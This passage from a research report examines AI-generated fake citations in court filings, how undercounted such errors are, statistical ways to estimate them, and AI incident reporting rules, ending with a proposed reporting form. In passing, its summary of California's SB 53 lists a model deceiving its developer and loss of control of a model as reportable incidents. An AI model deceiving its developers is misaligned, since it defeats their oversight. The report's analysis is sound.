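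Newer research still treats the problem as unsolved. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks that found invented citations and answers unfaithful to the retrieved text. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes hallucinations will occur and tries to help reviewers spot omissions and unsupported claims. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. In the defender's example, an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity cited a case that did not say what the tool claimed.

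*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most reported court incidents have involved consumer chatbots, not commercial legal tools. Without usage figures, this does not show that the legal tools are safer. Errors like Howe's are also harder to catch because the cited cases exist.

### Search answers taken as sources

An English prosecutor appears to have taken a false citation from an AI answer in a web search. In April 2026 Ravinder Dhillon of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a nonexistent 2024 ruling, *R v J*, according to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026).

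The boy was challenging the decision in the High Court. His lawyers received the record on October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing, and found the error. Dhillon then said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real case from 2009. The other side objected that the case did not support her points, as had happened with the replacement cases in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided the mistake did not affect the outcome, because they rejected the boy's criticisms of the legal principles she had applied.

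The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) attributes the AI explanation to the Guardian, which understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from "conducting legal research using the internet". The AI explanation is plausible, but it rests on the newspaper's reporting.

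### Several signatures and no check

Five lawyers put their names on the *Lexos* briefs, and none of them checked the citations. Robinson publicly admonished all five and based further penalties on what each had done.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Used ChatGPT and wrote most of the disputed text | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the Kansas court, a report to his state regulators and a written checking procedure |
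| Christopher Joe | Led the case but did not read the briefs | $3,000 fine and a written checking procedure for his firm |
| Kenneth Kula | Did not read the briefs and was on holiday abroad when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper | Read and filed the briefs as the team's Kansas lawyer | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Made minor edits as the junior lawyer | None |

The others trusted Seth, and he did not tell them that he had used ChatGPT. Doell's superiors did not expect him to question the work of a much more experienced lawyer. Cooper had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but this time nothing looked wrong to him. A careful reader can notice that a citation is missing a page number, but may not notice an invented quotation without opening the case.

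Overstock listed the errors in its reply brief. Eight days later, Seth asked for permission to correct them. Robinson did not notice for several months, because nothing in the court's list of filings mentioned possible misconduct.

Assigning someone to check the draft may not be enough. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* describes a motion that Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, drafted with Claude because of "tight time constraints". He sent it to an associate for fact-checking, and he also generally reviewed the cited cases to confirm that they applied. The filed version still contained fake quotations, which a lawyer can miss while confirming that a case is relevant.

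### A lawyer who suspected AI and kept quiet

Daniel Pallen's brief in the Third Circuit case *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* summarized eight earlier agency decisions to argue that the agency had treated his client inconsistently. The summaries came from a non-lawyer, whom one of the judges identified as the client. Pallen edited the language but did not look up the decisions. Seven summaries were inaccurate, and the eighth decision did not exist. Pallen had several chances to correct the brief.

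The government spent four pages of its response brief on these errors. By then Pallen suspected that the summaries came from AI, but he still did not check them. In February 2025 he filed a reply that called the mistakes "immaterial". A few days later he concluded that AI had generated the summaries, but he did not tell the court. He did not look up the decisions until May, after the judges ordered him to supply copies.

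In *McCarthy*, the court reprimanded the lawyer for incompetence. Two of the three judges were not convinced that he had broken the duty of candour, because Pennsylvania's rule covers only false statements that a lawyer makes "knowingly", and he had not read the decisions. The third judge would have found a breach of candour and imposed a harsher penalty. Nebraska's highest court interpreted the duty more broadly in Lake's case, holding that failing to review a brief adequately was enough to breach it.

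On the majority's reading, a lawyer who suspects a problem may be better off not checking, at least under the candour rule. But the majority also wrote that it would have decided differently if Pallen had checked the citations after the government's response and reported the errors.

### Policies that did not prevent errors

Buchalter had a detailed AI policy before Bernstein filed his brief. Lawyers could use only approved tools, and had to tell their supervisors and confirm that the output was accurate. The firm also blocked some AI services on its computers. It said Bernstein appeared to have broken all of these rules.

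Joe's firm banned AI altogether, but the ban did not cover Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson wrote that a ban without training, enforcement or a way to verify citations was not enough, and ordered Joe to introduce procedures to ensure citations were accurate. Seth promised never to use AI to find cases again, but she found that insufficient too, because it did not address his failure to understand the tool and check its results.

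The CPS had an AI policy and erred more than once. It told the Guardian that its rules prohibit using AI to make legal decisions and require human checks. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that CPS lawyers had also cited two fake cases in an extradition matter. Accounts differ on when the CPS admitted this. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, gives February 2026, two months before Dhillon wrote her record, while Rose gives July. If Rose is right, the CPS may not yet have learned anything from the extradition case when Dhillon made her mistake.

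A policy on AI tools may also have no effect on a prosecutor who thinks she is doing an ordinary web search. A rule requiring someone to open every cited source and check every quotation against it would apply wherever the text came from.

### Model, product, workflow or person

An error can have several causes. For example, a model generates a fake quotation, a product presents it without a warning, a law firm has no procedure for checking it, and a lawyer signs the filing that contains it. Court orders provide much better evidence about the roles of the firm and the lawyer than about those of the model and the product.

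In *Lexos*, *Farris* and the New Mexico appeal, lawyers admitted that the false text came from AI. Their admissions are good evidence that the tools can fail in these ways, but their accounts can be incomplete. Seth linked eight of the eleven errors to his two searches and did not explain the other three, all of which involved invented quotations. Measuring error rates requires controlled tests, such as those by Magesh and colleagues or the Princeton researchers.

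It is harder to tell how much product design contributed. Westlaw contains the opinions that Howe's draft misquoted, so CoCounsel could in principle have checked the quotations against the originals before showing him the draft. The Sixth Circuit's opinion does not discuss whether it did, and the only vendor material in the opinion is a press announcement. Buchalter did not say whether Copilot had marked its additions to Bernstein's draft. A design problem seems likely in both cases, but proving it would require the software's logs or evidence from the company.

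The workflow is clearest in *Lexos*, because all five lawyers gave sworn accounts of who had written, read and signed what. Pallen's case is the best example of personal fault, because he said when he first suspected that AI had been used and admitted that he did nothing about it.

Checking the original sources would have prevented the errors in all of these cases, so courts can easily blame the person who signed. That is reasonable when deciding on a penalty, but it can make AI errors look more like a problem of careless people than they are. If users are equally careless, a tool that invents twice as many quotations will cause more errors.

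Courts also must rely heavily on lawyers' explanations of why they did not check. Seth's mother and aunt were in hospital when he wrote his brief, and both later died. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that William Ghiorso, the Oregon lawyer in *Doiban*, had "serious health issues". Stress may well make people check less, but these accounts, like Crabill's, come from lawyers hoping for a lighter penalty.

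Judges can test some of these explanations. Seth claimed that he had written about 95% of his brief himself, but Robinson compared the brief with the corrected version and rejected the claim. She had no similar way to test his claim that he had never used ChatGPT before. Other accounts are even less reliable. For example, the judges found that Heather Hersh's response to the Fifth Circuit (2026) was not forthcoming.

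### Failures that rarely reach the records

Court records best capture false statements that someone can check against a source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest kind of legal hallucination, and that tests should also cover authorities the model leaves out. If an AI tool misses the best case for a client, the brief contains nothing false to find, and the opponent has no reason to mention the case. If the missing case hurts the client, the opponent will probably cite it, but the judge may assume the lawyer overlooked it.

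Bad advice outside court is also hard to detect. A client who signs a poorly drafted contract may not discover the problem for years, if ever. The CPS case is a partial exception, because Dhillon put the false citation in an internal record rather than a court filing. That record still came to light only through a lawsuit.

Leaks of confidential information usually leave no trace in the finished document. Investigators sometimes discover them from records while looking into something else, as with the Dutch medical adviser's breach of confidentiality.

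The English police officer's request for a "tear-jerking" victim's statement is a rare example of AI making evidence more slanted. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the officer also quoted the sentencing guideline and asked Copilot for a statement that would justify a higher sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a search for invented facts might have missed the problem. The court refused to let the offender challenge his sentence, but it wrote that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny. Here the bias came from the officer's instructions, but if a model slanted a statement without being asked to, the prompt would not reveal it.

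AI agents can also do harm without writing anything false, for example by deleting a file or sending a confidential document to the wrong person. A regulator could still discipline the lawyer responsible, but the complaint might describe only a lost file or a breach of confidence, especially if the client did not know the lawyer was using an agent.

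## How many errors never reach the record

A database of court rulings can include an AI error only if someone noticed it, someone told the judge, the judge wrote about it and a compiler found the ruling. The number of recorded cases is therefore a product:

recorded cases = errors made × chance noticed × chance raised × chance decided in writing × chance collected

Each chance applies only to the errors that got through the previous stage. Nobody has measured most of these chances, so the table uses invented numbers. It compares two imaginary court systems that each receive 100,000 AI-assisted filings a year.

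| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with an AI error | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed | 20%, leaving 2,000 | 50%, leaving 1,000 |
| Raised | 50%, leaving 1,000 | 80%, leaving 800 |
| Decided in writing | 60%, leaving 600 | 75%, leaving 600 |
| Collected | 80%, leaving 480 | 80%, leaving 480 |

Both systems produce 480 recorded cases, although AI-assisted filings are five times as likely to contain an error in A as in B. Someone who saw only the database could not tell the two apart.

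Filings with more fake citations are also more likely to be noticed. Suppose an opponent looks up five of the 20 citations in a brief, chosen at random. If one citation is fake, the opponent has a 25% chance of finding it. If ten are fake, the chance of finding at least one is over 98%. Bloomberg Government describes a Texas brief that cited only one real case, which the opposing lawyer had supplied. Almost any check would have exposed that brief, so filings like it are probably overrepresented in the records compared with filings that contain a single fake.

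### Where errors drop out

Opposing lawyers miss some fake citations. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer copied nonexistent cases from an earlier brief. The federal appeals court in Chicago criticised the opposing lawyer for not catching them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge in *Nuvola v. Wright*, the Minnesota case in which a lawyer overlooked an opponent's fake citations, wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense".

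Judges miss fake citations too. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit found more citations to nonexistent decisions as soon as it looked at Sethi's briefs in two other cases. Without the first case, the court might never have found those errors.

Someone can also notice an error without telling the judge. Barago cites *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a federal case in New York, as a sign that lawyers do not always alert the court when an opponent points out their mistakes. If the opponent also keeps quiet, perhaps because the two sides are about to settle, the error will not appear in any ruling.

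Whether a court's opinions mention an error can depend on a single judge. In a Texas appeal that Charlotin lists as *In re Paula M. Miller*, the warning about apparently AI-generated quotations came in a concurring opinion, which a judge writes separately from the court's main ruling.

Some data exist on the final stage, professional penalties. By Vaquill's count, about 20% of the US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database (116 of 587) are flagged "professional sanction". If the same share applied to the imaginary systems and all the filers were lawyers, 96 of the 480 cases would end in such a sanction, or about 1% of the errors in A and 5% of those in B.

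A small sample of the database's entries is roughly consistent with the 20% figure. Charlotin lists 18 US entries involving lawyers for rulings from April 22 to May 6, 2026. Two mention a referral to a bar regulator and three others mention a compulsory course, so five would qualify if the flag covers both. None mentions the suspension of a state licence. Licensing bodies have therefore probably disciplined well below 20% of these lawyers. That share could still rise, because most of the entries are from 2026 and bar cases are slow.

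### Why a rising count need not mean worse AI

In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reported that cases of litigants caught misusing AI had increased sevenfold that year. The product formula shows how this could happen without any change in the AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-assisted filings doubled, the chance of noticing an error rose from 20% to 35%, and the chance of collecting the ruling rose from 40% to 80%:

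2 × 1.75 × 2 = 7

All three appear to have been increasing. AI use in legal work is growing, and Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Checking is probably increasing too, because courts have begun to penalise lawyers who miss an opponent's fakes. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* interprets the refusal to award fees in *Noland* as a sign that courts consider such checks part of professional competence. Collecting improved when Charlotin started his database in 2025 and readers began sending him cases.

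People without lawyers are also filing more cases. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 55%, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3%. The study does not prove that AI caused the change, but the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT's release and then began rising at an increasing rate.

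Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The test combined unusually even sentence lengths, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that the same test flagged. This left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a court's standard form. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones from the same period. Even if the error rate per citation stayed the same, more citations per filing would mean more filings with errors.

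However, some of these errors may be less likely to be discovered. Among finished cases, 48% of those with flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. A defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a case before answering it, so an opponent may still have read the citations, but perhaps nobody reads them in cases that end very early.

Separating these explanations would take different data for each.

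| Possible reason for a higher count | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More people use AI | The share of filings drafted with AI in each period |
| People file more papers | Court docket figures |
| Opponents and clerks check more | The number of filings they checked and how thoroughly |
| Judges write about errors more often | The share of complaints about citations that judges address in a ruling |
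| Compilers find more rulings | The same search, repeated on each year's opinions |
| AI makes more errors | The error rate in random samples of AI-assisted filings from each period |

Docket figures are already available. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, searched US cases from June 30 to August 1 and found 22 in which courts or opponents had identified nonexistent citations. The same search could be repeated every summer to keep the collection method constant.

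Canada's experience suggests that disclosure rules do not reliably reveal how many filings involve AI. Its Federal Court has required litigants to declare AI-generated content since late 2023, but only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 did so, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. The chief justice told Law360 Canada that when someone asks a conference audience who uses AI, more than half raise their hands. Those lawyers may not use it for court papers, but the number of declarations is almost certainly far too low.

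### Small firms and plaintiffs' lawyers

The lawyers in the records are not a random sample either. Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database with rulings between June 2023 and October 7, 2025, and looked up who had filed the faulty papers. She counted 129 firms and government offices, because some cases involved several firms. Half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger.

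The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15, such as bankruptcy and family cases, fit neither category. Of the 34 cases with a named AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small-firm lawyer using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. This fairly describes the recorded cases, but the pattern has at least three possible explanations.

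Small firms may check AI output less. A solo lawyer has no associate to look up the citations and may not be able to afford a good research service. But the 90% figure supports this explanation only if small firms file much less than 90% of all court papers. If they filed 80%, their papers would be 2.25 times as likely as larger firms' to end up in the database, but if they filed 90%, both would be equally likely to end up there.

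Plaintiffs' lawyers may also face more careful opponents. A company that is being sued often pays its lawyers by the hour to scrutinise the other side's brief, while many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings and earn nothing extra for checking a defence brief. Prosecutors' papers may have received less scrutiny too. Pfefferkorn found no US entries for prosecutors by October 2025, but Charlotin has since listed *Kjoller v. California*, and a Georgia murder appeal followed in May 2026. Another possible reason for the lack of earlier entries is that prosecutors started using AI later.

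Finally, large firms may be better at keeping errors out of court rulings. They can afford to reimburse an opponent, withdraw a brief or settle the case before a judge investigates.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If small firms check less, fake citations should be more common in a random sample of their filings than in one of large firms' filings. If small firms' opponents check more, the error rates should be similar, but a larger share of small firms' errors should lead to rulings. If large firms resolve the problem quietly, their dockets should contain more corrected or withdrawn briefs that no judge discussed. Charlotin's database cannot be used to test any of these predictions because it contains only errors that led to a ruling.

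### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of AI cases:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both

Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The second list includes 30% of the cases on the first, so it presumably includes about 30% of all cases. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500. The two lists together contain 290 different cases, so about 210 are missing from both.

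The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. If the second compiler copies another 50 cases from the first list, the second list grows to 200 cases and the overlap grows to 110. The estimate then falls to 364, although the true number of cases has not changed.

The existing lists share sources. Liu and colleagues merged their list of more than 1,000 filings with Charlotin's, so comparing the two would be nearly useless. Charlotin credits outside sources for 15 of 50 entries from late April and early May 2026, and the same people may send cases to other compilers. Famous cases cause a similar problem even when nobody copies, because every compiler hears about them. Lists that cover different courts cause the opposite error, because they overlap too little and make the estimate too high.

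The warnings that Westlaw and Lexis attach to opinions may be a better pair. A researcher would first have to count how many opinions carry both warnings. Both companies probably find the most obvious cases, so the estimate would be a minimum.

Even with two independent lists, capture-recapture would estimate only the number of written rulings about AI errors. The estimate would leave out fake citations that no judge discussed.

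### Auditing a random sample of filings

A direct way to find the missing errors is to check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone complained. No such audit of court filings appears to have been published. If auditors checked 1,000 briefs and found fake citations in ten, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Dividing the number of recorded cases by the estimated number of faulty filings would then show what share reaches the record.

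Auditing the citations in briefs would take considerable work. Liu and colleagues downloaded 323 federal appeal briefs, containing 27,949 different citations, to test citation checkers. They could not find 2,854 of the citations (10%) in CourtListener, mostly because these used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. At those rates, auditors of 1,000 similar briefs would have to check about 87,000 citations and look for nearly 9,000 of them elsewhere. The federal courts' own records system also charges by the page.

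Auditors would also overestimate AI errors if they blamed AI for every citation they could not match to a case, because people make citation mistakes too. The pre-ChatGPT briefs in the Princeton study contained 17 clear errors, such as citing volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of 567. The researchers could not find the cases for three other citations on Westlaw, but they were not confident that the cases did not exist. They also mention a 2009 order from Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation.

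### Measuring the excess over a pre-AI baseline

One way to allow for human error is to measure how often citations failed to match before chatbots existed and count only the increase. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers.

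The researchers extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and another search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some real works still had no match, so the researchers did not treat every unmatched title as a hallucination. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they used that level as the baseline. In simplified form:

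estimated hallucinations = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots) × number of references

| Collection | Excess share, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

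Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. They consider this a minimum. It leaves out real papers cited for claims they do not make, which can be harder to detect.

The method cannot identify which individual references are hallucinations, and something other than AI could have raised the share of unmatched references. But papers whose text looked more like AI writing also had more unmatched references, so AI is the most likely main cause.

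The study also measured how often errors get past the people who might stop them, which nobody has measured for courts. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers then found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

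Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to 10% of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. If court filings follow the same pattern, most faulty briefs contain only one or two fake citations, which an opponent's spot check is likely to miss.

The results are also relevant to Pfefferkorn's small firms. Hallucinated references were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. The researchers checked all the papers in the same way, so opponents' scrutiny cannot explain the difference. This makes it more plausible that lawyers who work alone actually file more fake citations, although scientists and lawyers may use AI differently.

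A second audit of biomedical papers found a similar rise but a much lower level. Fortune (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 (about 0.2%) in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The gap probably comes mostly from how each team identified fake references, so an audit of court filings would need to publish its rules for doing so.

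Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in legal filings because law lacks the tools science has for checking references. That is uncertain because, although free databases of court opinions have gaps, legal filings, unlike scientific papers, face opponents with a financial reason to discredit them.

The baseline method would suit courts partly because it can work with an imperfect citation checker. If the checker wrongly flags the same share of sound citations in old and new briefs, those false alarms mostly cancel out. Suppose it flags 8% of citations in briefs from 2019, when almost all were sound, and 9% in briefs from 2026, and that it catches 90% of fakes. The estimated share of fakes in 2026 is:

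(0.09 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) ≈ 1.2%

The complaints that Cohen-Sasson collected would be a good place to start, since they run from 2018 to 2025 and include the outcome of each case. Researchers would have to compare similar courts and types of case in each period. They would also have to check that the database covered recent decisions as well as older ones, because a gap in coverage would look like an increase in hallucinations.

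## Using disciplinary records for AI incident reporting

Disciplinary records miss too many errors to show how often AI fails, but they could help people learn why it fails. An incident report is a structured account of an AI failure, written so that others can learn from it. One good report can expose a fault that affects thousands of users, even if nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed. Court orders and bar settlements contain some of the information needed for an incident report, although judges and regulators write them for a different purpose.

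### What an incident reporting system needs

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares such systems on seven dimensions, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. For AI errors in professional work, six elements matter most:

- a definition of what to report
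- a duty or a reason to report it
- a standard form, so that people can compare reports
- an analyst who works out causes and looks for patterns
- a route back to whoever can fix the fault
- protection for people who report their own mistakes

The table scores American disciplinary bodies on each element, from 0 (missing) to 2 (adequate). The scores are rough judgements.

| Element | Courts | Bar regulators | OED | Medical boards |
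|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty or reason to report | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Analyst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Courts receive the only score of 2 because an opponent can gain from exposing a fake citation. They also receive a point for definition because Florida's new rule and the Texas proposal specifically address nonexistent or fabricated authorities. Medical boards receive a point for the form because their reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank follow a set format, though it was not designed for AI.

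All four investigate individual cases, but none publishes comparisons of how the AI failed. They can make a licence holder work differently but cannot make a developer change its software. Bar regulators, OED and medical boards keep many minor cases private, which protects reputations, but they do not promise a lighter penalty to someone who comes forward.

### Whether a fabricated citation counts as an AI incident

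Existing AI incident systems range from public databases that accept almost any harm to laws about catastrophes.

| System | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline | An ordinary fabricated citation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | None | Probably |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | The monitor collects news stories | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | None | Possibly |
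| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | Almost never |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |

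The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its definition of an incident starts with "an alleged harm or near harm event" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), so a fake citation that costs an opponent money should qualify. Editors review the submissions. Like Charlotin's database, it depends heavily on a few people. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

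The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident more narrowly, as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". A false citation that a judge relied on could therefore be an incident if someone lost legal rights because of it, while one that an opponent caught immediately might be a hazard. But the OECD's incident monitor finds cases through the news media, so it could easily miss an order that no journalist covered. In 2025, the OECD planned to let people submit cases.

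Article 73 of the EU AI Act provides the most developed route for incident reports to get back to the developer. A provider must report a serious incident to a national authority, investigate it and take corrective action. Before telling the authority, the provider cannot alter the system in a way that might hide the cause. It must usually report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

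Article 73's reporting duty formally began on August 2, 2026, but companies will probably have little to report under it until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The duty applies to those systems, and in July 2026 the European Union amended the law to postpone the rules that define them, without moving Article 73 itself. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems classified by their use and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that some providers, including many that build a system on their own general-purpose model, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

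A lawyer's ordinary chatbot would generally not be high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the high-risk list includes some tools intended to help judges research the law. If such a tool invented a precedent and someone lost a fair hearing because of it, the provider might have to report a breach of fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

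The American laws are narrower still. In California, a critical safety incident means death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted that definition but set a 72-hour reporting deadline, much shorter than California's usual limit (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither law would require OpenAI to report an invented court case.

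Researchers already treat these cases as AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of reported AI failures, includes a $2,000 penalty for a Texas lawyer, a $1,000 donation ordered in Utah and a $31,000 penalty for a firm in California. The AI laws were written for much more serious harm, so the first legal duty to report such errors would probably have to come from courts or professional regulators.

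### Mata v. Avianca as an incident report

The OECD has also published a standard form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, chosen from 88 candidates. The table applies them to Judge Castel's order in *Mata*, with related fields grouped and compulsory ones marked with an asterisk.

| Field | What the order supplies | Who could fill the gap |
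|---|---|---|
| Title*, description*, date, country | Lawyers filed a brief with nonexistent decisions in New York on March 1, 2023 | No gap |
| Supporting material* | The order and an attached fake opinion | Schwartz's chat history is in the court file |
| Submitter* | Blank | A court clerk |
| How the AI was involved* | Facts that fit "overreliance" and "human error" | A clerk would choose the categories |
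| System name and version | ChatGPT, no version | Schwartz or OpenAI |
| Developer and user organisation | The law firm that used it | Anyone can add OpenAI |
| Severity*, type of harm* | Wasted time and money, and fake opinions bearing real judges' names | An analyst would choose the categories |
| Amount of harm | A $5,000 penalty, which does not measure harm | Avianca's lawyers, from their bills |
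| Unintended or wrongful use | Schwartz took ChatGPT for a "super search engine" | No gap |
| People affected | Mata, Avianca, the court and the judges named | No gap |
| Effects on rights, AI principles and critical functions | Not classified | An analyst |
| Industry, business function | Legal services, court filings | No gap |
| Breadth of deployment, usage rights | Blank | OpenAI, and Schwartz for his type of account |
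| Faults in the training data or model | Blank | OpenAI |
| Several AI systems interacting | No sign of this | Schwartz |
| Task and autonomy | A chatbot wrote text and could not file it | No gap |
| Action taken | A penalty and letters to the client and judges | OpenAI, for any change to ChatGPT |
| Steps to reproduce the failure | Some of the prompts | Schwartz or OpenAI, for the version and settings |
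| Additional information | The lawyers' delay in admitting the problem | No gap |

A clerk could complete all seven compulsory fields on the OECD form using the order and some judgement about categories. But the form makes the AI system's version and the steps to reproduce the failure optional. A valid report could therefore have the same gaps as Charlotin's database, where most entries name no tool. A policymaker would learn from such a report that a chatbot had invented cases for a lawyer, but an engineer would not know which model to test.

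Most orders would leave more gaps than the one in *Mata*. In a case like Ardestani's, where the regulator never established the cause, even deciding whether to file an AI incident report would involve guessing.

### A short form for courts and regulators

Most of the missing information is easiest to collect when a judge first demands an explanation. At that point, the filer may still have the chat history and already has to answer under threat of a penalty. A court could attach the following form to its show-cause order, and a regulator could include it with its first request for information.

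| Field | Possible answers | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status of AI use | Admitted, found, suspected or denied | Filer, then judge or regulator |
| 2. Product and version | Names, or "unknown" with a reason | Filer |
| 3. Sources and tools available to the AI | Web search, legal database, uploaded files, other software, none | Filer |
| 4. Task | Research, drafting, editing, summarising, checking, other | Filer |
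| 5. Instructions and output | Copy of the relevant conversation or log, or why it is missing | Filer |
| 6. What was wrong | Invented source, false quotation, misstated source, false evidence, omission, harmful action | Judge or regulator |
| 7. Checks before use | None, asked an AI, asked a colleague, opened the sources | Filer |
| 8. Discovery | Who noticed, and the dates of the error, its discovery and any correction | Filer and clerk |
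| 9. Harm | Cost, delay, effect on the client or patient | Everyone affected |
| 10. Related cases | Numbers of other proceedings about the same error | Clerk |
| 11. Notice to the developer | Date sent and any reply | Clerk |

Field 1 would keep the Matos case separate from cases of admitted AI use. Field 4 would distinguish Bernstein, who wanted Copilot only to improve his writing, from Schwartz, who wanted research. Field 7 matters because *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) observes that early sanctioned lawyers often said they did not know AI could invent information, or thought it worked like a legal database. Mitchell knew to ask for verification but asked an AI system to do it. Training about hallucinations might help those early lawyers, but Mitchell needed a check that did not use AI. Field 10 would stop a researcher from counting Sethi's case three times.

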